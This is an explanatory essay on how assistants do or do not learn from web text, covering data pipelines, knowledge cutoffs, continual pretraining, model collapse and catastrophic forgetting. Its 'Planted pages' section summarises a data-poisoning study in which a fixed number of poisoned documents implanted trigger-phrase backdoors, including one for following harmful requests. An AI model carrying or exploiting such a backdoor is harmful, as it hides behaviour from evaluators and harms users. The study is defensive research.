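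Ordinary web pages don't closely resemble phone messages. Xu and Zhang report that pretraining on chat-like text written by a large language model improved next-word accuracy by 22.8 percent over pretraining on web pages, before any training on users' data. Sun and Sun (2024) explain in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* that Google also looks for new words on users' phones.

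By 2026 Google had moved the training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it. Google's servers can decrypt it only inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor designed to keep the server's operator from seeing inside. Only programs that Google has listed in a public log can run on the data, and the decryption keys expire. Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition it published in 2024.

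The old method wasted much of the available data. While Google trained a Japanese model over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The others were often left out because the server never gave them work or something interrupted them. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. For English, training took three weeks instead of two months, and the limit on what the model could reveal about any one phone was three times stricter. Typing speed stayed about the same. The largest model Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, so the method is still far from training an assistant like Apple's or Gemini Nano.

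### Four changes that users call learning

A device can seem to have learned when its software has stored a preference, fitted a profile to its owner, trained an adapter or installed a new model. For example, a keyboard might fit a profile by counting what its owner types after "see you". If it counts "soon" 30 times and "tomorrow" 10 times, it can give "soon" a probability of 30/40, or 75 percent, and suggest it first. The counts persist and improve the keyboard's suggestions, but they don't help with any other task.

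| Change | Where it sits | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Stored preference, such as a vegetarian diet | A note in the memory store | What the user says or does; a web page only if the assistant saves something from it |
| Fitted profile, such as the word counts | A small file of numbers | The owner's behaviour |
| Adapter trained on the device | Extra weights beside the frozen model | The owner's records, in the iPhone experiment |
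| New model delivered by update | A complete new set of weights | The maker's training data, including a large amount of web text |

Only the new model draws on the internet at large, and the maker's crawler collects those pages before the model reaches the device. A Gboard update also includes what Google has learned from other people's typing, so the keyboard can improve for someone who has hardly used it.

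Erasing the phone without restoring a backup would remove any preferences, profile or adapter stored only there, but the new model would remain.

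## How web text enters a model, and what newer text adds

An assistant's weights take in text from the wider internet only when its maker trains a new model and installs it. If a cook publishes a recipe for bean soup in May 2026, the kitchen assistant can give that recipe without searching only after the page has passed several rounds of selection and the maker has trained a model on it and released that model. The third premise also requires that a model trained on newer pages get better at tasks like the three jars.

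### From a web page to a release

A crawler must first reach the recipe. Crawlers are programs that follow links and save the pages they find. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own, while many other developers start from the snapshots of the public web that the Common Crawl foundation has published since 2007. Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later step can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

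Developers rarely publish what happens next, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, documented it for a dataset called FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes building the dataset from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

1. Software extracts the main text of each page and leaves out menus and layout.
2. Filters drop adult sites, pages that are probably not in English and pages full of repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remain.
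3. A comparison of the pages within each snapshot removes near-copies, which leaves 20 trillion.
4. More filters remove leftovers such as short lists and bare menu text. The finished dataset has 15 trillion tokens.

To find near-copies, the software breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. If the pages share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the chance of that is

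1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which is 5 percent at *s* = 0.5, 77 percent at 0.75 and nearly 100 percent at 0.9. If another site copies the soup recipe and changes only a line or two, FineWeb will probably keep just one of the two pages.

Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once, but it barely helped. In one snapshot from 2013, they removed 90 percent of the text, and the remaining tenth had more adverts and lists of keywords than the discarded text. They switched to comparing pages only within each snapshot, so a page that stays online for years can appear in the training data many times.

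*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces a real page along this route. The page came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. It got into FineWeb with a timestamp that matches Common Crawl's capture to the second, and the language filter classified it as English with 98.5 percent confidence. The paper's reconstruction of the pipeline kept only 3 percent of such pages.

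A developer can filter the text further. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report describes a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu, made this way. Meta's Llama 3 model rated 500,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to imitate those ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and discarded everything that scored below 3. This removed 92 percent of the text, which may well have included the bean soup page.

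If the recipe survives, it supplies a few hundred of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Post-training follows. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes several kinds, including reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The attempts are judged by people or checked by a program. The developer then tests the trained model and decides on safeguards. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as an earlier model, based on its assessments.

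### How old the text is at release

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September, so that model could have learned the May recipe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, so GPT-6 Astra could not have learned it, even though the model reached Amazon's cloud service only on 8 September, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

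The table adds four older models. Their cutoffs come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and their release dates come from *Anthropic's large language models*, a wiki page on systems-analysis.ru. The gap runs from the last day of the cutoff month to the release date.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 5½ months |
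| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 2½ months |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 8 September 2026 (on Amazon's cloud) | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |

A model's training data gets older while the model is in use. Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when the newest text in its training data will be 14 months old. On its help page, the company writes that "we're constantly updating Claude's data" and, in the same sentence, that each model has a cutoff. Someone could easily take the first part to mean that the assistant they are using keeps learning.

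A new version isn't always trained on newer text. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 share a cutoff month, and Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

Most of the text is also much older than the cutoff, because a fresh crawl includes many old pages. *Dated Data* (2024) examined RedPajama, an open training set that included a recent copy of Wikipedia. More than 80 percent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, and the model trained on it most closely matched Wikipedia as it was in mid-2019.

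### Starting again or carrying on

A developer that wants newer knowledge in the weights can train another model from scratch on old and new text together, or resume training from the existing weights, which is called continual pretraining. Continual pretraining costs less, but it can overwrite old knowledge. Hou and colleagues describe a simple recipe that kept this loss of knowledge close to zero in models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters. The developer raises the learning rate again when training resumes (the learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights) and mixes in a little of the original text, a technique known as replay.

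Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), from Apple and the University of Washington, tested such updates in *TiC-LM* using 114 Common Crawl dumps from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first dump, then updated it month by month on the rest. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with cutoff dates about two years apart, each on all the dumps up to its cutoff.

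One version of replay gave half of each month's training to the new dump and split the rest equally among all earlier ones. By the 101st month, each of the 100 older dumps supplied 0.5 percent of the text. Another version gave every dump the same share, so by that month the newest one got only about 1 percent. The researchers also tried lowering the peak learning rate from month to month, so that later updates moved the weights less.

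They measured the average cross-entropy penalty on pages they had kept out of training. The figures below show how much higher each method's penalty was than that of the model trained from scratch on all months up to July 2024, so lower figures are better.

| Method | Training tokens | Older months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
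| Equal share for every month | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half replay, falling learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replay, the model did best on the current month and worst on older ones. A difference of 0.082 means it gave the correct next token a probability about 8 percent lower, since e^−0.082 is 0.92. Compared with retraining, half replay with a falling learning rate did almost as well on older text and better on newer text, with 2.6 times less computation. The last column shows that every method did much worse on text from months it had not yet reached, which is why makers update models at all.

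The saving is smaller than it sounds because it comes from comparing one continual run with seven separate training runs. The last of the seven used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run, and Li and colleagues found that the continually trained models still performed worse at equal token counts. Continual pretraining therefore makes sense for a maker that wants a reasonably current model throughout the eleven years. A maker that needed only one model, in July 2024, would have done better to train it from scratch.

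The best mix of old and new text also depended on the subject. This table gives the same kind of penalty for text from the current period, without the falling learning rate.

| Test text | New text only | Half replay | Equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to maths questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Manual of NumPy, a 1995 programming library | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Answers to programming questions | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
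| Manual of PyTorch, a 2016 programming library | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Mathematics changes slowly, and the early dumps held the most useful pages on it. Replaying them for PyTorch meant training on pages written before PyTorch existed. No method beat retraining on every test. More selective replay might do better. *When to Review* (2026) proposes checking how well the model still predicts each old example and scheduling the earliest replay for those it is forgetting.

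### What newer text buys

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, measured knowledge and general ability separately. They trained six open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on 6 billion tokens of highly rated FineWeb-Edu text from crawls made after that model's cutoff. They then tested the old and new checkpoints on questions drawn from daily news and on thirteen standard tests of things like school science, arithmetic and common sense.

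Five of the six models improved on news from after their original cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best model, OLMo2-7B, gained 0.09. On the thirteen general tests, every model's average stayed within 0.01 of where it had been. So the new text did make the models better informed about recent events, without making them noticeably more able. (They also lost some answers along the way. OLMo2-7B newly got right 25 percent of the true-or-false questions about recent events, and newly got wrong 13 percent.)

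Some of the gain may come from better guessing, since following the news until June helps someone guess what happens in July. The models also improved by 0.028 on average on questions about pages published after their new training text ended, and they can't have read those answers.

Six billion tokens is a small update, however. Google's Gemma, one of the six models, had already trained on about 2 trillion, so the update was only 0.3 percent as large. The researchers also tried 40 billion tokens of slightly lower quality, which made little or no difference to news knowledge in the three models they compared. As they raised Gemma's learning rate, its general scores kept improving even after its recall of facts had begun to worsen. An update aimed at improving ability might therefore have achieved more.

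Li and colleagues ran something closer to a full update. Their model averaged 48.5 on 22 general tasks after training on only the May 2013 dump, and 49.9 after further training on all 113 later months together. Eleven years of newer web text added 1.4 points, some of which may be due to the extra training rather than the age of the text. Both experiments used small models, so they are poor guides to difficult work. Tools change, especially in programming, and a model that hasn't been trained on text about the current ones will fail at jobs it could otherwise do.

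Hugging Face came closest to isolating the effect of a crawl's date. It trained 192 models of the same size, two for each of the 96 snapshots, on the same number of tokens. Some snapshots produced far better models than others. The most recent few did well, which fits the belief that newer text helps. Hugging Face checked whether the sites in each snapshot had changed and whether test questions had leaked into the text, but it found no conclusive cause for the differences.

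The benefit of newer text is clearer for recent knowledge. *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that a model trained on newer text could outperform a model 60 percent larger that had only older text, and that larger models went out of date just as smaller ones did.

### Where gains in ability come from

Choosing text more carefully can make a model more capable even when the text is no newer. Penedo and colleagues trained models on the same crawls, changing only the filter, and the models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) agree in *Nemotron-CC* that strict filters bring large gains on benchmarks, but object that these filters discard 90 percent of the data, leaving too little for long training runs like the 15 trillion tokens behind Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers recover some of that data by having a model rephrase web text.

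More training on text of the same age also helps. When Li and colleagues doubled the training tokens from 220 billion to 440 billion over the same 114 months, with half replay, the penalty on the current month's text fell from 0.042 to 0.007.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable results rather than more web pages. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, continued pretraining an existing model, Kimi K2.5, on a large body of text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning to train it on simulated programming sessions. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, the average score should rise, while the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds should stay flat. Cursor found that both rose, but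 it was testing its own product, partly on its own benchmark.

The second stage also builds on the first. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code after pretraining, the more reward it earned during reinforcement learning. Web text can therefore contribute to an ability that appears only after reinforcement learning, so it is hard to assign each stage a fixed share of the gain.

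None of these experiments measures how much each training ingredient contributed to the progress of a leading model such as GPT-6 Astra. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same large model several times, changing one ingredient each time. Outsiders can't do this because developers treat their choice of training data as a trade secret. Comparing two Claude releases is a rough substitute. Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7 with the same January 2026 cutoff, and the wiki describes it as an upgrade for complex reasoning and long programming tasks. If the improvement is real, newer web text is unlikely to have caused it.

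### When GPT-4 changed under the same name

New versions can also do worse. In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users thought GPT-4 had gotten worse, and a study seemed to confirm it. The researchers asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent.

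Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* they repeated it with 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version still answered "prime" almost every time, and the June version almost always answered "not prime". They argued that neither version was doing the mathematics. The March version listed the divisors to check, then answered without checking them. They distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt, and argued that only the behaviour had changed.

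In the revised *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. Its score still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The June version called 98.7 percent of the numbers composite. Answering that way scores about 50 percent when half the numbers are prime, regardless of whether the model can identify primes.

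The March score alone can't show that GPT-4 was testing for primes, because a simple rule would match it. In that range, 67 percent of composite numbers end in an even digit or a 5. Anyone who called those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and 67 percent of the composites right, for a total of 84 percent. This doesn't show that GPT-4 used the rule. Chen and colleagues read eight of its worked answers and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions.

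The clearest change was in how well GPT-4 followed instructions. The researchers had asked it to reason step by step about primes. In March this raised its score from 59.6 to 84.0 percent, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it left out the steps and answered in about four characters. Similarly, its score on a counting task with no yes-or-no answer to guess fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent. Meanwhile, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 percent on primes, and GPT-4 improved at questions that require combining several facts.

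Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later wrote that they saw no evidence of lost capability, but that bringing it out took slightly different prompts. They had assumed that models get their capabilities from pretraining and that later training mostly draws them out or suppresses them. If Cursor's results are right, reinforcement learning has since made that distinction less clear. The distinction also doesn't help a user whose prompt has stopped working. The programmer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, but complained that nobody could build dependable software on it because OpenAI changed it every few months without release notes.

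### A series of versions as one slow learner

The belief that assistants get smarter by reading the internet is easier to defend if "the assistant" means every model sold under the same name. Such a series learns from the web, and partly from its earlier models. Meta used Llama 2 to help select the training text for Llama 3. Anthropic trained Sonnet 5.5 on a mix that included text generated by other models, and says the mix may also include conversations that users have allowed it to use.

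Earlier models also affect the web. Hugging Face counted phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", in each Common Crawl snapshot. Their frequency was roughly stable until spring 2023 and then rose steeply. People also write about chatbots and their mistakes. If someone posts in February that an assistant failed the three-jars puzzle and includes the solution, a model with a June cutoff may learn the answer from that post. Over several years, a series of such models could fairly be called one slow learner that reads the internet, even though some models are worse than their predecessors.

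Textbooks improve in much the same way. The fifth edition can correct mistakes that readers found in the fourth, but a pupil's copy of the fourth stays as it was. Each new model likewise exists because people chose its training text, paid for the training and decided to release it. Learning can also carry over to a model with a different name. Composer 2, for example, began as Kimi K2.5. In continual pretraining, each version starts from the weights of the one before, which makes the series more like a single learner, but customers still receive finished copies.

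## Whether the open web is a good teacher

Developers choose the text for each new model, so the gains they get from web text don't show what a system would learn by reading the web on its own every day. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010, came close to doing that. It was meant to extract facts from web pages each day and get better at extracting them.

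### A program that read the web for years

NELL was not a language model. It stored short statements, such as that people serve tea with biscuits, each with a confidence score. Its developers called these statements beliefs. They gave the program hundreds of categories (sport, city, food) and relations, with about a dozen examples of each, and it then ran in a loop:

1. Several extraction programs proposed candidate beliefs, each from a different kind of evidence. *NELL2RDF* (2018) describes one that used spelling, for instance that words ending in "burg" could be cities. Another used nearby words such as "mayor of", and a third used page layout, such as a list that already contained known cities.
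2. Another program compared the candidates with one another and with fixed rules. Every beverage is a food, for example, and no beverage is a city.
3. NELL promoted the best-supported candidates. A belief counted as high-confidence if one program scored it at least 0.9 or several programs proposed it independently.
4. NELL retrained the extraction programs on the updated beliefs and started again.

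Much of NELL's reading was rereading, because it worked largely from a stored collection of 500 million web pages from 2009. The team enlarged the collection to 1.2 billion pages in 2017. NELL could also run 100,000 Google searches a day.

Carlson (2010) reported that NELL had 242,000 beliefs after 67 days, an estimated 74 percent of them correct. By July 2017 it had 117 million, 3.8 million of them held with high confidence. To test whether NELL's reading had improved, the team took the beliefs saved at 12 points up to November 2016, retrained NELL from each set and graded about 11,000 of the resulting predictions by hand. They left out any on which people had already given feedback. Accuracy among NELL's most confident predictions rose over the period.

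This is good evidence that a system can improve by reading the web for years. But NELL improved at one job, and people helped. Over the first 802 rounds, they sent in about 85,000 corrections, nearly all of them flagging false beliefs. The developers also added harder kinds of task by hand once NELL could manage the easier ones. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) explains that people occasionally stepped in to prevent semantic drift, in which early mistakes become training examples and pull a category away from its meaning.

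NELL still drifted. It correctly listed "quarterback" and "first base" as positions in sports teams, but it also began to classify phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions. It could not easily detect the mistake because its checks could only test whether its beliefs agreed with one another.

Progress also got harder. NELL found most country names in its first few hundred rounds and then kept searching for more. Its early list of emotions included "gladness" and "loneliness", and later additions included "incredible lightness". Its most confident predictions were more than 95 percent accurate for rivers but well below 50 percent for capital cities. The team's growth figures run to July 2017, after 1,064 rounds. By then the developers thought NELL needed a way to detect where it had stopped learning. They also thought that fixed parts of its software, such as the procedure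 for finding noun phrases, could limit its learning.

### When models learn from models

NELL's mistakes became part of its own training data. Something similar can happen across the whole web, because later language models train on pages containing text generated by earlier ones.

Suppose the web holds 100 recipes for bean soup, and one of them uses lupin beans. A model learns exactly how common each bean is and writes 100 new recipes, which replace the originals. Each new recipe has a 1 percent chance of using lupins, so the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In that case, no later model can learn about lupin soup from the web. If the process repeats, the chance that lupins have disappeared is about 53 percent after two rounds and about 73 percent after five.

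Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse for this kind of decline in 2023 and published their best-known study of it in 2024. They trained models on the output of earlier models, and the later models lost the rare cases first.

The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024), found that collapse doesn't occur if developers add the generated text to the original data instead of replacing the original data with it. In the soup example, five rounds of adding would give 600 recipes, and at least one would always use lupins.

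The difference also appears when the task is to estimate an average, such as the cooking time of bean soup. Let *V* be the variance (the expected squared error) of an estimate from the first 100 recipes. Each model then writes 100 more, whose times vary randomly around its own estimate. If every batch replaces the last, each round adds another *V*, and the error after *G* rounds is

*G* × *V*

If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/*G* of the data. Its random error therefore shifts the estimate by 1/*G* as much, which adds *V*/*G*² to the variance. The total is

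*V* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*G*²)

which never exceeds π²/6 × *V*, or about 1.64*V*. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) supports the same conclusion for a wider range of statistical models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this result because it used a stricter test, comparing mixed data with the same amount of purely real data. It found that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models generally degrade more if the synthetic data differs enough from the real data. After ten rounds of the cooking-time example, the error is 10*V* with replacement and 1.55*V* with accumulation. With a thousand real recipes, it would be 0.1*V*. So adding generated text while keeping the real data prevents runaway decline, but is still far worse than adding the same amount of real text.

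Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent runaway error but isn't necessary, because error also stays bounded when synthetic data is added to the real data instead of replacing it, even as the real share falls towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data this way prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some other models still collapse badly. The question was still open in August 2026, when *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warned that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but also cited a proof that enough real data keeps training stable.

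A maker that trains on every Common Crawl snapshot published so far is accumulating data, because the archive keeps the old pages. An assistant that trained only on each day's new pages would be closer to replacing its data, especially if AI wrote a growing share of those pages.

### How much of the web AI writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95 percent interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

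Software that detects AI text makes many mistakes, so the study first measured its errors. Its main detector, Open Pangram, was run on pages from before 2022, when AI had written almost nothing on the web. It flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages as AI-written, and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. On test sets of known AI text, it caught 72.5 percent of the English samples and 36.3 percent of the others.

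The basic correction is simple. If *p* is the true share of AI text, *s* the fraction of AI text that the detector catches and *e* the fraction of human text that it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is

*f* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*

and so *p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*). If the detector flagged 25 percent of English pages, the true share would be (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 30 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version with a second detector for English text, and they let the error rates vary with the type of page. The estimate for other languages is the weaker part, because the test samples covered only some languages and came from older models.

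Other studies counted different things. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked at newly published websites saved by the Internet Archive. It used 33 monthly samples of English-language sites up to May 2025 and a commercial detector, Pangram v3, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Pew Research Center used Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl. ChannelNews reports Pew's overall figure in *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*.

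| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same crawl, pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |

The two estimates for new pages agree, but the overall figures for English differ, and correcting for detector errors wouldn't eliminate the difference. Pew counted pages with significant signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues also counted pages that AI had only edited, which may explain part of the difference.

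None of these figures covers social media well, because many platforms block crawlers and Visokay and colleagues left out texts shorter than 500 characters. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a now old estimate that AI wrote about 2.5 percent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024.

AI text isn't necessarily bad. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes Dolezal and colleagues, who found that websites became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone as AI text increased, but found no statistically significant fall in factual accuracy. For a model in training, the more likely problem is a loss of variety, as with the lupin soup.

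### What popular posts did to four models

People also write plenty of text that teaches a model little. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this with posts from Twitter, now X. They trained copies of four open-weight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on two sets of posts. The "junk" set contained posts shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The control set contained posts longer than 100 tokens that had drawn no response. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, and every copy then had the same short training in following instructions.

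These are the results for Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely:

| Test | Original model | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

The control posts also made the model worse, so part of the harm came from further training on tweets of any kind. The additional harm from junk was larger. In 84 percent of its wrong answers on the science questions, the model trained on junk gave no reasoning before its answer, as might be expected after training on very short posts. But length wasn't the whole cause. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the science score was 16.6 points lower for junk than for control posts, compared with 10.0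 points when they selected by length alone. A filter based only on writing quality could miss this kind of junk.

Diluting the junk helped a great deal. When junk made up 20 percent of the tokens, the science score was 71.2, less than a point below the control. In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini selected the junk by looking for posts with superficial topics or attention-grabbing language. A model trained on a mixture with 80 percent of this junk scored no lower on the science questions than one trained on the control posts. Only pure junk lowered the score, to 67.7.

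The researchers trained the damaged model on 50,000 examples of good instruction-following, 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but this only partly repaired it. Its gap to the original model shrank by more than half on long texts, to 9 points, but only from 20 points to 17.3 on the science questions.

The researchers call this a pilot study and say the effect may not extend to other platforms. They tested only small models and gave the junk to finished models in one concentrated dose, whereas a developer would normally mix such posts into trillions of tokens of other text. The results are more relevant to an assistant that keeps training on whatever is popular that day than to one trained the usual way.

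### Planted pages

Dilution may not protect a model against deliberately planted text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

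The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of them. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so they didn't test whether a crawler would have found them or a filter removed them. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and leading models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. But when the researchers fine-tuned finished models to follow harmful requests after a trigger phrase, success again depended mainly on the number of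 poisoned examples.

If the effect of planted pages depends on their number rather than their share of the text, reading more of the web gives little protection. A system that reads ten times as many pages gets a larger share of good text only if the number of bad pages increases less than tenfold, and it has ten times as many chances to pick up a planted one. Ordinary tests can also miss the effect, because the model behaves normally until the trigger phrase appears.

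### What filtering can and cannot do

The best argument for the web is that developers have kept getting better models from it, partly by using filters like the one behind FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face's comparison of web snapshots is also somewhat reassuring about AI text, since models trained on the most recent snapshots did well even though these contained many phrases typical of ChatGPT. But that comparison dates from 2024, when AI wrote much less of the web.

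Filtering cannot remove AI text completely. Visokay and colleagues found AI text in 328 of every 1,000 English pages. A filter with Open Pangram's error rates would discard 238 of those 328 pages and miss 90. It would also discard about 30 of the 672 pages that people wrote. The share of pages with AI text would fall from 33 to 12 percent. If *Strong Model Collapse* is right that only a vanishing share is safe, no filter this inaccurate can lower the share enough.

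Developers can also choose which sites to collect text from. The share of pages with AI text was 29.5 percent on .com addresses but about 6 percent on .edu and .gov. It was 11.6 percent on the few hundred most central sites, meaning those that other important sites link to most, and 27.5 percent on the least central. But a crawl limited to central sites would miss most small businesses, local groups and personal pages.

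A developer may want generated text in the training data, provided something outside the model checks it. The proof in *When Models Don't Collapse* covers the case where no corrective signal is available. A developer who generates 1,000 puzzles like the one about the three jars can have a program test every solution and keep only the correct ones, so mistakes don't pass to the next model. Su and colleagues instead had a model rephrase web pages, so the original pages supplied the facts. Neither method guarantees variety. For example, a model could write 1,000 correct puzzles that are all about jars.

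### Reading without a filter

An assistant that trained on every page as it arrived would lose these safeguards. The iPhone in Geyko and colleagues' experiment could have trained on about 2,600 pages a night. If it had picked them at random from the August 2026 crawl, about 620 would have contained AI-generated text, and nothing would have removed the spam, the near-copies or the planted pages.

An automatic filter could run every night, but someone has to check whether it works. Penedo and colleagues did this by training test models on each filter's output, which takes time, and new text has to be held back until the results are in. NELL read continuously, but it also held back candidate facts until its checks supported them, and people still had to correct the errors that got through.

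## Whether new learning can be added without losing the old

Training an assistant on new pages could make it worse at something else, even if every page were true and well written, because a neural network stores new learning in the same weights as old learning. Researchers call such a loss catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it is just as hard to avoid in today's large language models. The fourth premise, that an assistant's gains accumulate, therefore holds only if the gains keep outweighing the losses.

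### How one lesson damages another

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show the problem. Suppose it estimates how many minutes beans need on the stove, using *a* for tinned beans and *a* + *b* for dried beans. Tinned beans need 10 minutes and dried beans need 60. Both weights start at 0.

The developer first trains the model on dried beans. The model's estimate for dried beans is *a* + *b*, so every correction raises both weights by the same amount, and training settles at *a* = 30 and *b* = 30. The developer then trains it on tinned beans alone. The estimate for tinned beans is just *a*, which falls from 30 to 10. The model now gets tinned beans right, but its estimate for dried beans has dropped from 60 minutes to 40.

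The model could have learned both lessons, since *a* = 10 and *b* = 50 would get both right. Training on tinned beans can't find those values, because *b* doesn't affect the estimate for tinned beans and so training never corrects it. In a language model, one weight can likewise affect many unrelated answers. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) cites studies in which training on a series of new tasks harmed reasoning, reading comprehension and the ability to follow instructions.

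A network can also lose plasticity, which means it gets worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues described this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). The bean model has only forgotten, so a few more examples of dried beans would fix its estimate. If it had lost plasticity, those examples would barely help.

### Measuring gains and losses

To track forgetting, researchers test a model on every task after every stage of training. Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be the accuracy on task *j* after stage *i*, with *R*(0, *j*) for the original model. Here are invented scores for a kitchen assistant that trains on three tasks in turn:

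| | Recipes | Shopping lists | Puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30.0 |
| After stage 1, recipes | 80 | 36 | 20 | 45.3 |
| After stage 2, shopping lists | 70 | 75 | 24 | 56.3 |
| After stage 3, puzzles | 50 | 65 | 60 | 58.3 |
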